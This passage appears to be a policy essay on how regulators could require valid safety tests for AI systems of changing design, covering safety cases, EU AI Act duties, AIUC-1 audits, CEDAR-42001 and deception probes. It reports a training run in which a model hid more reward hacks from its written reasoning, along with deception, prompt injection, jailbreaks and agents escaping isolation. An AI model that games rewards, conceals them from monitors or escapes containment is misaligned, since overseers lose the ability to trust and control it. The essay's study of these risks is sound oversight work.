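OpenAI's 30-minute rule could apply to any architecture for which the company had a working monitor. A law could require such a monitor without naming a particular one. For example, it could require developers to test whether a system deceives its operators, using a method they have shown to work on systems of that design. This would still be a process requirement, and it would not become outdated if developers stopped building language models. However, developers would have to provide evidence that the test works, along with its result. The state laws don't require such evidence, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it only in general terms.

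Several existing or proposed schemes come close to such a rule. All of them still need somebody to judge whether a method works.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company wants its planner to run a laboratory robot, and its main claim is that the planner will not make a dangerous pathogen there. It might support this with four narrower claims:

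- In a simulated laboratory, the planner failed at every forbidden procedure, even when staff gave it that goal.
- The simulation is realistic, because 200 harmless procedures had the same results in it as in the real laboratory.
- An interlock keeps the robot arm away from the pathogen freezer.
- Staff will reopen the case if anyone changes the planner, the robot or the stock of materials.

A company that only had to test its planner could stop after the first claim. A safety case also requires the company to argue for the second claim, which is the reason to trust the test. A reviewer can then question whether 200 harmless procedures reveal much about forbidden ones that use different equipment.

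If the company later replaces the planner with a different kind of system, the main claim stays the same and the reviewer can see which evidence no longer applies. How much evidence is lost depends on the type of argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to do the harm, that outside safeguards would stop it, or that it is able to but would not try. Tests of ability mostly still work after a change of architecture, but evidence about what a language model would try to do comes largely from its written reasoning. As systems become more capable, developers can no longer use the first argument and have to rely more on the other two.

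A safety case also has to state its assumptions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model, which is a good place for a reviewer to start. Unstated assumptions are harder to notice. The developer writes the case and wants it to succeed, and a reviewer who has only worked on language models may not know what is missing from a case about a planner.

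### Revalidating a test after the design changes

Staff can repeat the pathogen test by putting the same 500 questions to the new model, but to revalidate it they must find out whether those questions still distinguish dangerous models from safe ones.

Advice to repeat tests is common. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, write that red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, has to be repeated, especially after a "structural revision". They also cite a comparison of DeepSeek and GPT models, which found that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round safety training) differs substantially between models that send each input through only some of their subnetworks and models that use the whole network. Both kinds are language models, so even a modest design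 change can make old test results unreliable.

A duty to revalidate could set a numerical standard. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a deception test misses no more than 10 per cent of deceptive systems. If the developer builds *n* deceptive systems and the test catches them all, it needs

0.9^*n* ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* = 29. The regulator could apply this standard to any architecture. But the 29 systems have to be independent examples of deception. If engineers made them all by the same recipe, they may count as little more than one, and it takes an expert to judge how different the recipes are.

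The rule also needs to define which changes trigger a new assessment. The EU's AI Act requires one for high-risk systems after a "substantial modification". When a system keeps learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. This is a sensible way to avoid daily reassessment, but it relies on the provider's ability to predict what the system will learn.

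In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt an old emotion-recognition network in new software and treated the two versions as equivalent, while accepting that they might behave differently in some edge cases. That was reasonable in a study of how certification works, but a regulator would have to decide whether the main risks lie in those edge cases.

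### The European quality-management standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that recognize emotions or screen job applicants, to have a quality-management system. Once the EU has published a harmonized standard's reference in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements.

Autischer and colleagues explain that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act, because the standard covers management systems and not individual AI systems. The Act also protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights whatever objectives and risk criteria a company sets for itself, and it requires each system to be accurate, robust and secure.

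The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, and opened it to public comment in October 2025. The prefix "prEN" marks it as a draft, and a draft creates no presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in March 2026, but that alone did not give it this legal effect either.

The new standard has to support Article 17, which has stricter testing requirements than ISO/IEC 42001. A provider must have procedures for testing and validating its system before, during and after development, state how often it will carry them out, and have a procedure for managing modifications. It can't opt out of these duties even if its own risk assessment finds them unnecessary. However, Article 17 doesn't specify which tests suit which architecture. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider also assesses its own system.

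Testing can add to what documents show, as Autischer and colleagues found when they assessed their emotion-recognition system. The system came from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of detailed technical questions from the German research organization Fraunhofer, covering two of the catalogue's six subjects, reliability and fairness. The original data included too little information about people's race and age to allow a fairness assessment. After they replaced the data, technical tests revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance. Once they corrected these, the system met the criteria for both subjects.

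The same team improved and assessed the system, which is a weakness. Its job was also easier in one respect, because people can label the expression in a photograph, whereas nobody can label a vector as deceptive just by looking at it.

### Control audits with repeated testing

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Desai explains that it combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves technical tests every three months.

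Schellman, Desai's firm and the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says the standard's tests use thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC runs these tests and issues the certificate, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. An outsider therefore tests the agent itself, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require. Quarterly testing also keeps the results more current. If a fault appears at a random time, the next test comes about six and a half weeks later on average, compared with 26 weeks for a yearly audit. An agent that updates its weights every day would still go through about 90 versions between tests.

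*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, lists several weaknesses in the standard. It does not define "AI agent", so vendors decide which of their products to submit. They also choose their auditor. Vendors can meet some judgement-based controls on safety and society with documents alone. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis.

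AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. This gives them a good incentive to prevent harms that lead to prompt claims, such as an agent issuing wrong refunds. The incentive is weaker for deception that nobody discovers, or for a disaster that costs far more than the policy covers.

The scheme also depends on experience with today's agents. One of the main risks it covers is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A planner that doesn't read text isn't vulnerable to this, but it may have other weaknesses. When a new architecture appears, there are no real incidents to turn into scenarios, so AIUC's staff would have to imagine the scenarios.

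### CEDAR-42001 and the Cruise robotaxi

An audit of a management system can also show engineers which part of a machine needs testing. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to do this for robots, vehicles and other AI systems that act on the physical world. It splits clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions. For each question, the auditor decides whether the company conforms, as in an ordinary audit, and then assigns the finding to governance or to one of seven layers of the machine, such as sensing, decision-making or human supervision.

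The auditor also scores each practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions: traceability, operation, monitoring, improvement and coordination between layers. The average of the last three determines the level of assurance, and 2.5 or more counts as high. A company that documents a practice well and carries it out conforms to the standard, but its assurance is low if it scores only 1 on each of the other three dimensions. Fixed rules then turn the results into a recommended action, such as testing the controller.

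Surve and colleagues tried the method on an invented robot company. It conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 89.9 per cent, but only 49 of those 143 answers, or 34.3 per cent, reached high assurance. Other ways of calculating the assurance level put that share between 22.4 and 46.2 per cent. Because they invented both the company and the scoring rules, these figures don't show how large the gap between conformity and assurance is at real companies. The example does show how such a gap can arise. The company had a well-tested emergency stop, but the communication network that carried stop messages to its robots was outside the scope of its management system.

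They also applied the method to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre finished.

From public records, Surve and colleagues could answer only 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty of the answers were failures to conform, which is unsurprising because accident reports concentrate on what went wrong. The failures fell into four groups:

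- *Perception*: the car did not keep track of where the pedestrian was.
- *Decision-making*: the car moved when it should have stayed still.
- *Human supervision*: remote staff may have lacked the time, authority and controls to stop it.
- *Governance*: the company's communication and incident reporting were deficient.

An ordinary audit would have recorded both the incomplete disclosure and the unsafe manoeuvre as major nonconformities. CEDAR-42001 assigns the disclosure to governance and the manoeuvre to the people who validate the car's control logic. This is an improvement, but Surve and colleagues knew what had happened before they scored anything, and they have not tested whether other auditors would give the same scores.

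The method recommends technical tests but does not replace them, and somebody else has to choose and judge them. In the invented company, 127 of the 159 questions concerned governance and the other 32 concerned the machine. The seven layers also depend on the machine having separable parts. A planner with an encoder and a predictor fits them fairly well. If a single network turned camera images directly into steering, an auditor would struggle to tell whether a mistake came from perception or decision-making.

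### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is the best example of a check that depends on architecture. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that this could be far more effective than monitoring only an agent's actions and outputs, and that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one, o3-mini. The check was never perfect, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) makes clear. It can also get much worse even if the architecture stays the same.

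In October 2026, Google reported an example involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that its designers did not intend. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report's figures. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

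Suppose a monitor catches every hack the model mentions and no others, and the number of hacks rises by 26 per cent from an initial 100, in line with the features in the solutions.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning, so caught | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned, so missed | 11 | 46 |

The monitor would report 10 per cent fewer hacks when there were 26 per cent more, and a manager could easily conclude that the training had worked. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as a reason why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

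That policy is a process requirement that protects a technical check, and companies need procedures to enforce it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for similar accidents. It warns that later models could inherit misleading reasoning habits if developers train them on the affected models' reasoning. Redwood also notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so keeping the reasoning readable was not a top priority. A duty to revalidate should therefore cover changes in training as well as architecture.

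### Replacing the lost checks

Each of the three test cases removes a different check.

| Test case | Check that would be lost | Best current candidate to replace it | What someone must still judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reasons without readable text | Reading the chain of thought | Probes that look for signs of deception in the vectors | Whether the examples of deception resemble the real thing |
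| Agent that keeps learning after release | A test of one fixed version before release | Automatic tests before each update takes effect, with the power to restore an old version | Whether the tests cover what the agent might learn |
| Planner built on a learned model of the world | Written questions and hostile prompts | A search in simulation for situations in which the planner does harm | Whether the simulation and the measure of harm are right |

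A probe is a simple program that looks for a pattern in a network's internal vectors. Engineers collect vectors **h** from episodes in which they know the model was honest or deceptive, and fit a list of weights **w** so that the score **w** · **h** is high for the deceptive ones. When the model is in use, a high score raises an alert. The probe does not need text, but engineers have to know which episodes were deceptive, and they must fit a new probe for each new model. A probe may also miss kinds of deception that its examples did not include.

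For the learning agent, engineers can freeze a copy of each proposed update, test it, and let it take effect only if it passes. Small risks then accumulate. If each daily update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful and passing anyway, the chance of at least one such update in a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.31

or 31 per cent. A test that would be good enough for a yearly release may therefore be far too weak for a daily one. The developer can make fewer updates or use a stricter test, and either way loses some of the benefit of continual learning.

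The replacement check for the planner is probably the most mature, because engineers already test robots and vehicles in simulation. A search program can vary the starting conditions, let the planner choose its actions, and keep the cases with the worst outcomes. The program needs its own measure of harm, because if it used the planner's cost function, it would overlook harmful outcomes that the function wrongly treats as good.

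### When no valid check exists

Suppose a developer has finished a model that reasons in vectors, but its probes fail to detect the deceptive models it built to test the probes, and it knows of no other method. One rule would forbid release until someone has a working test for deception. Another would allow release if the developer publicly states that it has no valid test.

The second rule is better than nothing. A hospital could read the notice and keep the model away from patients' records, and an auditor could no longer count a useless test as a pass. The rule also removes the false confidence that customers in the earlier example with 1,000 systems had after the test weakened. But it doesn't protect people who never see the notice, and if every developer published the same one, customers would soon stop reading it.

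The first rule, a ban, protects those people but also stops every honest system. In that example, 900 of the 1,000 proposed systems were honest and 100 were deceptive, so a ban would be worthwhile only if a deceptive system did more than nine times as much harm as an honest one did good. That is easy to believe of a system that runs a laboratory or maintains a power grid, but it may well be false of a chatbot whose answers a pharmacist checks. For a sceptic who thought half of the systems were deceptive, the harm would only need to exceed the good.

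A ban would also give developers a reason to fund research on tests, and to keep their models' reasoning readable for as long as readable reasoning was the only kind anyone could check. But it might delay a safer architecture because nobody had yet learned how to test it.

Developers would also have a strong incentive to call a weak test valid, so someone else would have to judge whether it is, preferably by trying it on deceptive systems that the developer had never seen. California's SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to do this, and the European code leaves the first judgement to the company.

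Release may be the wrong point at which to apply a ban. A ban on release would not have covered the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, but a rule that applied when a developer first gave a system tools or internet access would have.

Aviation regulators compromised between the two rules by allowing neural networks only where a failure would matter less. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer use an untestable model only in isolation or where a person checks every output. That seems the best available rule when the possible harm is severe. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a runway-sign reader, because the same model can answer a pharmacist's question and write an attack on a server. The developer would have to enforce the limits with access controls and isolated computers. Engineers can test these safeguards whatever the model's architecture,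 though OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.
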